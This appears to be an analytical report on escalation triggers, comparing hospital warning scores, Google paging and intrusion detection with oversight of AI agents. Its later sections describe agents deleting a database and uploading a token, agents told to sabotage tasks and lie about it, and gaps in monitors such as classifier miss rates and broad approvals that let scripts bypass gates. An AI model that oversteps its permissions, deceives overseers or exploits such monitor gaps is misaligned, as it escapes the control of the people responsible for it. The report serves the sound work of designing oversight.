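The most encouraging recent result comes from SCREEN, a trial of computer alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The trial covered 60,055 ward admissions in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021, according to Critical Care Reviews. The program raised an alert when a patient showed two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. It ran silently on every ward at first. The researchers then made its alerts visible to staff on one group of wards after another, in random order.

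The raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, because Covid-19 patients made up 11.8% of admissions with visible alerts and 5.2% without. But the benefit appears only in the adjusted figures, so the evidence for it depends on the statistical model being right.

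The adjusted result also seems too good to be true. Nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of the patients who set them off, but only 14% of those patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 7% when the alerts were hidden. That is roughly 330 extra patients given fluids, yet the adjusted result implies about 140 lives saved, or one for every two or three extra patients given fluids. The alerts could also have helped in other ways, such as by making nurses watch patients more closely.

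Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 randomised trials and found no clear effect on deaths from any type of system:

| System | Odds of death compared with usual care | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts based on fixed rules | 0.91 | 0.35–2.30 |
| Alerts based on predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61–2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 | 0.36–1.29 |

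An odds ratio below 1 favours the system. These ranges are so wide that the rule-based alerts could have cut the odds of death by almost two-thirds or more than doubled them. Adding SCREEN narrows that range to 0.53–1.41, which still includes 1, or no effect. The more sophisticated predictive models have no demonstrated advantage over simple rules.

Studies of NEWS and NEWS2 report better results, but the benefit is uncertain. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, combined 11 studies and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with the scores. However, 17 of the 20 studies in their review only compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score. Such comparisons can be misleading. During the MERIT trial, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell in hospitals both with and without the new teams. The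 one randomised trial in the review found no difference in deaths, and the overall benefit became uncertain once the reviewers excluded studies published only as conference abstracts.

The largest study in the review, with 13 million patients, found no difference either. But it compared English hospitals using NEWS with hospitals using other warning scores. It suggests that NEWS is no better than the other scores, but cannot show whether using a score is better than using none.

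Researchers also have to decide what counts as a good outcome. Another system, CONCERN, estimates risk partly from how nurses use the patient's electronic record, since their behaviour can show that they are worried before the vital signs change. In its trial, according to Yin and colleagues, more patients were unexpectedly moved to intensive care, but the adjusted risk of death was lower. MERIT counted such moves as bad outcomes, and they made up most of the bad outcomes it recorded. If its teams sometimes spotted a sick patient early and sent them to intensive care, the trial would have counted that as a failure even though the team had helped the patient.

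Better evidence may come from South Korea. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a randomised trial of AI alerts in several hospitals.

### Why Google pages engineers on symptoms

Google's reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use alerts called pages to interrupt the engineer on call when a service fails. They advise basing pages on problems users experience, such as failed requests, and leaving likely causes for the investigation.

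The main reason is to protect the engineer's attention. Ewaschuk thinks a person can respond with urgency only a few times a day. Google warns that engineers who are paged too often start to skim or ignore pages and may overlook a real one. An early version of Gmail, for instance, raised an alert whenever its scheduler dropped a single task. There were many thousands of tasks, each serving a fraction of a percent of users, so the team could not keep up with the alerts.

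Google recommends measuring at least four things: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how full the system is. The last falls under Ewaschuk's exception for causes whose symptoms would appear too late. Ewaschuk would include other likely causes in the text of a page. For example, a page might show that 10.7% of requests failed in the last three minutes and that part of the user database was down. The engineer then has a likely cause to check first, without getting a separate page about the database.

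Alerts based on symptoms can still go off too often. The team running Bigtable, a Google storage system, based its alerts on the average response time for a test program. A small share of very slow requests raised the average and set off far too many alerts. The engineers spent so much time sorting through them that they often missed the problems that did affect users.

They temporarily switched to the 75th percentile, the time within which three-quarters of requests finish. Suppose 95% of requests take 10 milliseconds and the rest take 500. The average is

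$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 500 = 34.5 \text{ milliseconds},$$

while the 75th percentile is 10. If the slow requests then take twice as long, the average rises to 59.5 and the 75th percentile doesn't move. The new alert was quieter because it ignored the slowest quarter of requests, including any real problems among them. Google considers the trade worthwhile because it gave the team time to fix the underlying faults.

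Google gives no figures for outages, repair times or missed problems before and after such changes, so its advice rests on experienced engineers' judgement. The advice also comes from a setting where mistakes often do little harm. A web team can wait for users to notice a problem because it can usually restore a slow site, but a hospital needs to act before a patient goes into cardiac arrest.

Reactor operators follow written steps, but Google's engineers also think a page that needs only a routine response should not reach a human, because software could handle it. They want each page to be about something new that requires thought.

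### Signatures and anomalies in network security

Intrusion detection systems monitor computers and networks for attacks. Signature matching compares activity with descriptions of known attacks, so it works from a list of scenarios. Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when activity departs from it, whatever the cause.

The Log4Shell flaw of December 2021 shows how signatures and anomaly detection differ. Attackers could take over a server by getting Log4j, a common piece of software, to record a short line of text. Once the flaw became public, security companies wrote signatures for the text, but attackers soon disguised it to get past them. An anomaly detector might have flagged the server for contacting an unfamiliar machine, even if nobody knew about the flaw. It might also have flagged the server for fetching a legitimate update from a new address.

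In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why network operators hardly used anomaly detectors despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things similar to its training examples, whereas a new attack may resemble none of them. Normal traffic also varies enormously, so unusual activity is common and usually harmless. Finally, mistakes are more serious than in many other uses of machine learning, such as recommending books, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

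Sommer and Paxson also pointed to what they called a semantic gap. The detector flags unusual traffic, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Anomaly detection can raise an alarm without a diagnosis, but the operator then has to make one with little information. Google's engineers similarly object to vague alarms, and say that an alert should almost never fire just because "something seems a bit weird".

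The promising research results were hard to trust because good test data was scarce. Companies rarely share real traffic because it contains private information, and the best-known public datasets came from simulations in the late 1990s. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to look for a narrow class of attacks and explain why a particular measurement should reveal it. This advice brings anomaly detection closer to a list of scenarios, though that list would be much broader than a list of signatures.

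Machine learning has since become common in commercial security products, usually alongside signatures, but testing it remains a problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in each. It also re-examined a detector built from several neural networks and found that a simple check on how often packets arrived was better at spotting an attack.

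Analysts still face the semantic gap. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed analysts whose job is to monitor alarms. The analysts attributed most false alarms to legitimate activity that matched the alarm's conditions. The detector had measured correctly, but someone who knew the organisation had to work out that the activity was harmless.

### New causes, false calls and missing responses

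Covid-19 was an unusually fair test of how early warning scores handle a new cause, because the disease did not exist when the Royal College designed NEWS2. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues pooled studies of Covid-19 patients and found that the score predicted deterioration with moderate accuracy, without anyone first having to add the disease to a list.

But the pandemic also exposed a weakness in the score. Any amount of extra oxygen adds 2 points, so a patient whose supply rises from 2 to 15 litres a minute keeps the same total if nothing else changes. Covid-19 patients could need rapidly increasing amounts, so the Royal College advised staff to treat a rising need for oxygen as a reason to call for help.

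Nobody has a comparable test for the other two fields. Google doesn't report how many unforeseen faults its symptom-based alerts caught. Security teams can't easily measure their miss rate, since they may never learn about attacks that trigger no alarm.

False calls are a problem in all three. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports, citing published studies and clinicians, that NEWS2 produces many of them. In *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) tested five scores on 50,645 patients and rated their ability to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones as only fair. Ewaschuk considers an alert "broken" if it is right less than half the time. Many hospital and security alarms would probably fail that standard, partly because the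 events they are meant to detect are rare. A hospital can tolerate more false calls than Google if each one requires only a quick bedside check.

Getting staff to call for help is harder than adjusting the threshold for calling. Scott and colleagues cite research in which hospital staff often failed to follow the rules for calling for help because of fear, hierarchy or low confidence. Deaths fell more in studies that introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with set rules for calling a team, than in studies of the score alone. Most of these studies had no control group, but the pattern is consistent with the calls that staff failed to make in MERIT.

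A score can only save a patient if somebody comes and knows what to do, which may also help explain why researchers disagree about the evidence. *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* reports growing evidence that rapid response systems, which combine a score with a team, reduce deaths and cardiac arrests. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* reports no clear benefit in the trials and reviews of early warning scores.

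A threshold can even discourage staff from calling for help. Nurses sometimes notice subtle changes before vital signs become abnormal, and *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* reports that they find it hard to justify their concern when the score is still below its trigger. Under MERIT's rules, serious worry alone was enough reason to call the team.

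## How are escalation triggers for AI agents written today?

Most escalation triggers for AI agents are action gates. Companies usually require approval before an agent deletes data, spends money or runs commands, whether or not anything seems wrong. Symptom-based triggers mostly serve as a backup, under names such as retry limits, budget caps and anomaly alerts. Scenarios appear mainly in laws and in AI developers' safety frameworks.

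### Approval by type of action

Claude Code's original default was a very simple gate: "every file write and bash command asks for approval", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. (Bash commands are typed instructions to the computer.) Users can still choose this Manual mode, but most sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile text the agent has read. Users can also add their own gates, which make Claude Code ask for approval even in auto mode.

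Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run commands or fetch web pages. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how long each approval lasts. Permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy can still require new approval if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier.

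OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that used a web browser, had triggers based on both the action and the website. Users had to confirm actions with real-world consequences, and they had to watch the agent work on sensitive sites such as email.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises agent builders to sort actions by impact and reversibility. Under its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, an agent takes low-risk, reversible actions freely, takes medium-risk ones while keeping the operator informed, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. The booking company from earlier might let its agent look up reservations freely, have it notify staff when it changes one, and require approval before it deletes a customer's record.

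Somebody has to keep these tiers up to date, because whether an action can be reversed depends on the system around the agent. For example, Railway now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, so the command that erased PocketOS's database might belong in a lower tier.

### Symptoms under other names

The limit on blocked actions in Claude Code's auto mode is a symptom-based trigger because blocks count toward it regardless of their cause. The agent might be stuck or following an attacker's instructions, or the classifier might be blocking actions by mistake.

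IMDA recommends requiring approval for "outlier or atypical behaviour" as well as for high-stakes and irreversible actions. One of its examples is a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the median is 12 kilometres, a 25-kilometre route would need approval whether the agent had misread an address, mixed up two stops or avoided a flooded road.

It also recommends alerts after repeated failed attempts to use a tool. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, uses a similar limit for an agent that fills in security questionnaires. Automated checks score each draft, and the run ends if the agent doesn't reach the pass mark in three attempts.

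*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) uses a more elaborate mixture. It proposes a controller, separate from the agent, that pauses the work and contacts a named person. The proposal has little official standing because it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Sato, the only author, works at a Japanese company, and the current version expires on March 5, 2027.

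Five of the draft's ten trigger classes are symptom-based:

- the agent declares that it is unsure;
- a reading crosses a limit set beforehand;
- the estimated cost of a job exceeds the remaining budget;
- spending reaches a warning level;
- the budget runs out.

Four classes cover particular situations, such as a conflict between two countries' laws or evidence of illegal activity. The remaining class is a gate, which sends chosen actions to a human. Separate rules require confirmation when an agent has retried the same action more than three times. They also require human review of medical, aviation and nuclear decisions, and operators can't turn that review off.

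For several classes, Sato requires the controller to rely on "observable structural conditions" and not wait for the agent to report doubt. This is straightforward for a budget, which a program can count. It is much harder for illegal activity, because somebody or something has to interpret the evidence, even if the condition is called observable. The draft also seems to contradict itself on illegal activity, because it sets off that trigger above a chosen level of confidence but forbids triggers that depend on confidence for that class.

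### Laws and safety frameworks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring and the courts. The overseer must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and stop the system. This resembles a symptom-based trigger because the overseer doesn't need to know the cause. However, the article specifies no reading or setpoint at which the overseer must intervene.

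The Act's effect on agents may also be limited. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that many agents will not count as high-risk. Companies that provide high-risk systems must design oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly require companies that use these systems to implement those measures. They do have to suspend a system when it poses risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Lawmakers have delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

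California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses scenario-based triggers. AI developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Someone must therefore establish that the developer lost control and that this caused the injury. Requiring that diagnosis is reasonable in a reporting law, which normally gives the developer 15 days, but a trigger for pausing an agent would come far too late if it required an injury first.

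Developers' safety frameworks combine scenarios with measurements, using the scenarios to decide what to test. OpenAI's 2025 framework names dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and requires safeguards when a model becomes capable enough to pose them. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its tests to get a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. These triggers usually apply to decisions about developing or releasing a model, so they would not stop an agent that was deleting a database.

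Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, a document it uses to train Claude, relies more on the model's judgement. It explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and sets firm rules only for a few high-stakes cases.

| Rule | Wording or condition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode | "edit files, run shell commands, or reach the network" | Action gate |
| Anthropic, Claude Code in auto mode | "three blocks in a row, or twenty across a session" | Symptom |
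| Tencent's CodeBuddy, editing files | "Approval required, valid only for that session" | Action gate |
| OpenAI's Operator | Actions with real-world consequences | Action gate |
| AWS | "high-risk or irreversible" | Action gate |
| IMDA, approvals | "Irreversible actions" | Action gate |
| IMDA, approvals | "Outlier or atypical behaviour" | Symptom |
| IMDA, alerts | "multiple failed attempts to call a tool" | Symptom |
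| Sato, medicine, aviation and nuclear power | "mandatory human review" | Action gate |
| Sato, spending | "Budget Exhausted" | Symptom |
| Sato, illegal activity | "Legal Violation Observed" | Scenario |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" | Symptom, but with no setpoint |
| California's SB 53 | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Scenario |
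| OpenAI's safety framework | Ability to help with a named danger, such as a cyberattack | Scenario, checked by tests |
| Anthropic's constitution | Special care before destructive actions | The agent's judgement |

The table includes examples of each type, so the number of rows doesn't show how common each one is. Gates are the most common in practice because products apply them to every action of a given kind. Symptom-based triggers usually fire only after several failures, unusual behaviour or heavy spending.

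### Do designers have to foresee the failure?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that kill-switches may not work well for agents. A kill-switch shuts a system down when certain events happen, so designers have to specify those events in advance. Agents often work in situations nobody anticipated, so the necessary trigger may be missing. They also criticise Article 14 for assuming that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse its actions.

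The argument is strongest against scenario-based triggers. Every automatic trigger needs something specified in advance, but that doesn't have to be the failure itself. For example, the booking company's record-count trigger and its gate on deletions could both work even when the agent deletes records for a reason nobody had imagined.

A weaker version of the argument still applies to symptoms and gates, because designers have to foresee which readings or actions matter. A trigger on deleted records won't fire if an agent leaks confidential documents through an approved email account.

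In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries reached a consensus in Singapore that relies mainly on gates for risky or irreversible actions. These gates work fairly well in new situations because designers can often recognise an irreversible action without knowing why an agent might take it.

The same consensus supports relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. When mistakes are expensive, proving reliability could take a very long record. If an agent makes no mistakes in $n$ similar deletions, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly $3/n$. After 1,000 clean deletions, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At the earlier costs of $5 for a check and $50,000 for a mistake, skipping the check saves money only when the error rate is below 0.01%. The company would need about 30,000 clean deletions to be reasonably confident of that. Even then, the record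 would be weak evidence of how reliably the agent handles a new kind of deletion.

Designers can also take the reverse approach and list what an agent may do. IMDA recommends denying by default any new kind of action that has no approval policy. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) develop a broader version, the "behavioral envelope", which limits the actions, permissions and structure of an application built around agents. The agents can choose how to respond to unforeseen situations within those limits, and the application can include checkpoints where it must wait for a human.

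An envelope doesn't prevent harm from a series of actions that are each permitted. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a student's meeting request, it has a sensible reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, although the leader considers mentoring important.

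Suppose students make 30% of the requests to an agent but receive 70% of its refusals. A trigger set to fire when a group's share of refusals is more than twice its share of requests would catch this, whatever the cause. But someone would first have to realise that refusals to students were worth counting.

The philosophical account therefore treats uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and drift as triggers within a larger set of instructions that people keep revising. It rejects a complete list because new facts can change what a rule should require. A researcher might reasonably let the agent decline unsolicited media requests, but not one from a long-standing collaborator writing as a journalist. People should inspect what the agent did and correct the instructions for the next run.

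This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list, but uncertainty, novelty and drift are not yet usable as triggers. Designers still have to choose how to measure each one and what level should trigger escalation, and the measurements may be unreliable. High stakes are easier to handle because designers can require approval for particular actions.

### The case for explicit lists

With an explicit list of triggers, such as a rule requiring approval for every deletion, the developer and the user both know when the agent should stop. After an incident, an investigator can check whether the agent asked for approval and who gave it. AWS recommends logging the reviewer, time and reason for every decision. It also warns that without clear criteria, some dangerous actions will go ahead and harmless ones will be delayed.

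Lists are also easier to enforce outside the agent. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers fixed controls in the surrounding software to written instructions, partly because a company can define and enforce such controls consistently. For example, the company can remove an agent's access to a deletion tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, does this for payroll. Its human resources director sets a payment ceiling before each monthly run, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. With salaries of $200,000 and a 5% margin, the hardware would block a $250,000 payment regardless of the agent's confidence in it.

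However, an agent may reach the same result by a route the list doesn't cover. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language. An auditor could confirm that delete commands still required a prompt, while a Python script could delete the same files without one. Auto mode now ignores such broad approvals, but a list should still control access to the data as well as the names of commands.

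The PocketOS deletion shows the same weakness. A gate on the agent's ordinary database tools would not have stopped a call made directly to the cloud provider unless the gate also covered that connection or the provider enforced it.

### The case for letting the agent decide

No list of triggers will cover every case where an agent should ask a question. Suppose the booking agent has permission to merge duplicate customer records and finds two records with the same name and birthday. It might notice that the addresses are in different cities and ask before merging them. Requiring approval for every merge would also catch this case, but it would interrupt hundreds of routine merges.

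Anthropic's constitution supports this kind of discretion. On long tasks, Claude should consider the delay from waiting for an answer and look for ways to keep working. But it should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. *Act or Escalate?* describes a similar trade-off but uses a fixed threshold, whereas Claude uses its own judgment.

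There is some evidence that models can judge risky actions well. In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the auto mode classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The classifier is also a separate model from the working agent, so its success doesn't show that the agent knows when to ask. Anthropic has also found that its agents check in more often on complex tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they ask at the right moments.

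The main objection is that an agent's judgement may fail at the same time as its work, as Cursor's apparently did at PocketOS. Commercial choices can also affect how often an agent asks questions. Anthropic designed auto mode to nudge Claude to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This makes the product more useful on long tasks, but when the agent doesn't ask, that is only weak evidence that it is sure.

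A sensible compromise is to let the agent add questions without letting it cancel the fixed triggers. Suppose the fixed triggers miss 20% of harmful actions and the agent fails to ask about 30%. If the misses are independent, both fail in only

$$0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$$

of cases. If the agent also misses everything the fixed triggers miss, the combined miss rate stays at 20%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because an unfamiliar situation can defeat both. The combination will also interrupt people more often than either method alone.

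Sato's draft includes a way to study this overlap. When a fixed trigger fires but the agent has declared no uncertainty, the controller records the discrepancy. Reviewing those records would show how often the agent missed a real problem and how often the trigger was a false alarm.

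## Which symptoms can be read in an AI agent, and how reliably?

The most reliable symptoms in an AI agent are ones a program can check against records the agent doesn't control, such as a reported total that doesn't match the figures a database returned. An agent's stated confidence is much less reliable. Readings from inside the model can detect deliberate deception fairly well, but they are poor early predictors of whether a run will fail.

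A supervisor can take readings outside the agent, from the agent's own statements, or inside the model:

| Where | Sign | How to read it | Harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Repeated failed calls | Count the errors that tools return | A harmful call that succeeds |
| Outside | Loops | Count identical calls | A single harmful call |
| Outside | Spending | Add up the bill | A cheap but disastrous command |
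| Outside | Permissions used | Compare the keys used with those the task needs | Misuse of a key the task does need |
| Outside | Gaps in logs | Look for missing entries | Actions on a system that keeps no log |
| Outside | Irreversible effects | Count deletions, payments and messages | Damage that the count doesn't cover |
| Outside | False reports | Recompute the agent's claims from tool results | A tool result that was itself wrong |
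| From the agent | Stated confidence | Ask for the probability of being right | A confident mistake |
| From the agent | Requests for help | Record when the agent asks | A problem the agent hasn't noticed |
| From the agent | Disagreement | Ask the same question several times | The same mistake every time |
| Inside | Signs of deception | Run a classifier on the model's internal activity | An honest mistake |
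| Inside | Unfamiliar input | Measure its distance from past inputs | Harm in a familiar setting |

Researchers have tested some of these signs much more than others. For example, nobody seems to have published a detection rate for gaps in an agent's logs.

### Counting what the agent does

The easiest symptoms to read are those a program can count, such as repeated tool calls. To catch a loop, the program can compare each tool call with earlier ones and raise an alarm after, say, the fifth identical call. The alarm would also go off for an agent that keeps checking whether a slow job has finished. An endless loop can run up a large bill or repeat an outside action, such as sending the same message. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of the code of 6,549 agent projects. The scan reported 74 possible endless loops, and manual review confirmed 68.

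Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, combines many such readings in one monitor, which works in four steps:

1. After each step of a run, a program records at least 43 numbers describing the agent's output, the tool it used, any error and the time taken.
2. Using healthy runs only, the monitor learns to predict the next step's numbers.
3. During a new run, it scores how far each step departs from the prediction and adds up the departures, so that small ones can accumulate.
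4. It raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit that only about 5% of healthy runs crossed.

Dubey introduced faults into live agents' runs and measured how often the monitor caught them. The results varied widely between test sets:

| Fault | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% on four of five test sets |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Garbled data from a tool | 5–50% |
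| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor was built without examples of failed runs, so in one sense every fault was new to it. A harder test used 30 runs without introduced faults, 11 of which failed on their own. The monitors caught only one of three runs with fabricated counts, and a version recalibrated for these conditions still raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. The monitors also missed seven other failures in which the agent stopped without finishing, but a five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven.

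Dubey also tried the monitor on two collections of runs that other researchers had labelled. In the first, it caught 4.8% of failures at an alarm threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, about what random alarms would catch. One reason was that 61% of those runs ended within three steps of going wrong. In the second, it caught 51% of runs in which the agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. The monitor is therefore better at detecting unusual behaviour than false content.

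### Checking the agent's report

False content is easier to catch by comparing the agent's report with the record. In an example from *AgentRx* (2026), a shopping assistant looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options. The paper's system writes a small check that counts the options in the tool's output and compares that count with the agent's. The check doesn't need a setpoint or any knowledge of why the agent might have miscounted.

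Dubey tested two checks like this. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results, and the other checked that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same set of runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised 11 false alarms (17%).

Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures from that set. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the same checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. This is the best result for any symptom described here, but with so few healthy runs, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

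The checks work so well partly because the tasks have totals that can be recomputed and calls that are known to be required. Someone has to identify these in advance, which takes more foresight than setting a spending limit. The checks would work for an agent that adds up invoices, but an agent deciding which of two customer complaints is more urgent has no total to recompute.

Some harmful actions also involve no false report. In one incident logged by Anthropic, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is meant to catch cases like this. It also works from more than 20 default rules about forbidden actions, so it isn't purely a symptom detector.

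The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for this classifier comes from 52 real actions, according to the website gu-log (2026). The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a stress test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (20%). Ordinary work is probably easier, so 81% is likely higher than the typical miss rate. But permissions are often unclear in unforeseen situations, where a supervisor would most want the classifier to work.

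### Measuring disagreement among five answers

A monitor can also ask the agent the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain why the comparison should use meanings and not exact words. Suppose the booking company's agent finds an unlabelled key, and a monitor asks it five separate times which database the key opens:

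- "The production database."
- "It opens production."
- "The live database."
- "The test copy."
- "The backup."

All five answers use different words, but the first three mean the same thing. The answers therefore fall into three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.6\times0.74 + 0.2\times2.32 + 0.2\times2.32 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

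The entropy would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 2.32 if each had a different meaning. With a setpoint of 1 bit, the result of 1.37 would send the question to a human, but a four-to-one split, which gives 0.72, would not.

Five answers can easily fail to reveal a model's uncertainty. If the model gives its main answer 80% of the time, all five will agree in about a third of trials ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). More samples would make this less likely, but they wouldn't expose a mistake the model makes consistently, since an agent that always takes a live database for a test copy has an entropy of 0.

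Failures are also harder to detect in long tasks, because a failure may depend on how several steps fit together. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) tested standard uncertainty measures on long agent tasks in two domains and found them close to random guessing at identifying failures.

### Is confidence a useful symptom?

Asking an agent how sure it is takes less compute than asking it the same question five times. But when Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

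Even when an agent's confidence is accurate at each step, it is a poor guide to whether the whole run will be correct. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in each of 20 steps, and each step is right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all 20 steps right in only 36% of runs ($0.95^{20}$). If its errors all occur in the same 5% of runs, it will get all 20 right in the other 95%. A supervisor who sees only the confidence at each step cannot tell these cases apart.

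Models also differ in how often they guess instead of admitting they don't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a factual knowledge test that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. In autumn 2026, guessing rates on this test varied widely among leading models.

If a company used "I don't know" as a trigger on these questions, every wrong guess would be a miss. Switching to a model that guesses more would therefore raise the miss rate even if the trigger stayed the same. The test covers factual questions, so the differences may not carry over to decisions about what an agent should do.

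A good score on this test also wouldn't show that a model is cautious enough for risky work. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model with probability $p$ of being right gains $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ points on average by answering, so it scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. But an agent that risks the $50,000 mistake considered earlier should ask for help unless it is 99.99% sure.

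An AI agent can have good reason to ask for help even when it is confident. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a system in which AI agents playing nurses, doctors and specialists review medical cases. Each agent gives a risk level, its confidence in that assessment and a recommendation on whether to escalate. The system often requested human review with confidence above 90%, mostly because it rated the risk as high or critical.

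An agent can be quite sure that a patient is in danger, so it makes sense that agents asked for help even when they were confident. A trigger that fired only below 90% confidence would have missed those requests. In a separate part of the study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy in sorting patients by urgency from 40% to 60%. This suggests that asking can be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the agents asked in the right cases.

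### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, then use it to score new activity. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

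Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained statements the model should have known were false. They tested the probes on agents doing office and computing tasks that were not in the training data. In half of the 700 runs for each model, they told the agent to pursue a hidden second goal.

After every step the agent took, researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the model's answer as "No" in one copy of the transcript and "Yes" in another, then compared the probe's scores for the two. A large difference suggested that "No" was a lie.

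On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe flagged 73% of steps taken after sabotage began, with false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. When the model reviewed its own transcript, it caught only 30% at a similar false alarm rate. The same type of probe caught 65% on Kimi K3 but 29% on Nemotron-3 Ultra, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

These results are encouraging because the probes had to recognise sabotage after training mainly on simple falsehoods. But the researchers chose each threshold using the same runs on which they measured detection, so the results are somewhat better than they would be in use. The agents were also instructed to sabotage the task, and an agent that became harmful without instructions might have different internal activations.

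The probes are designed to detect statements the model believes are false. They would probably miss an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake, because the agent would believe its own account of what it did. In another test, the researchers trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials made to business customers but only 2% of the same denials made to free users. The model behaved normally with free users and may not have "believed" that it had the goal.

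Engineers can also measure how far an input lies from familiar ones. With a single reading, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If healthy runs average 12 tool calls a minute with a standard deviation of 3, a run with 21 calls is three standard deviations away. For a set of readings $x$ with average $\mu$, the Mahalanobis distance extends the idea by allowing for readings that usually rise and fall together:

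$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

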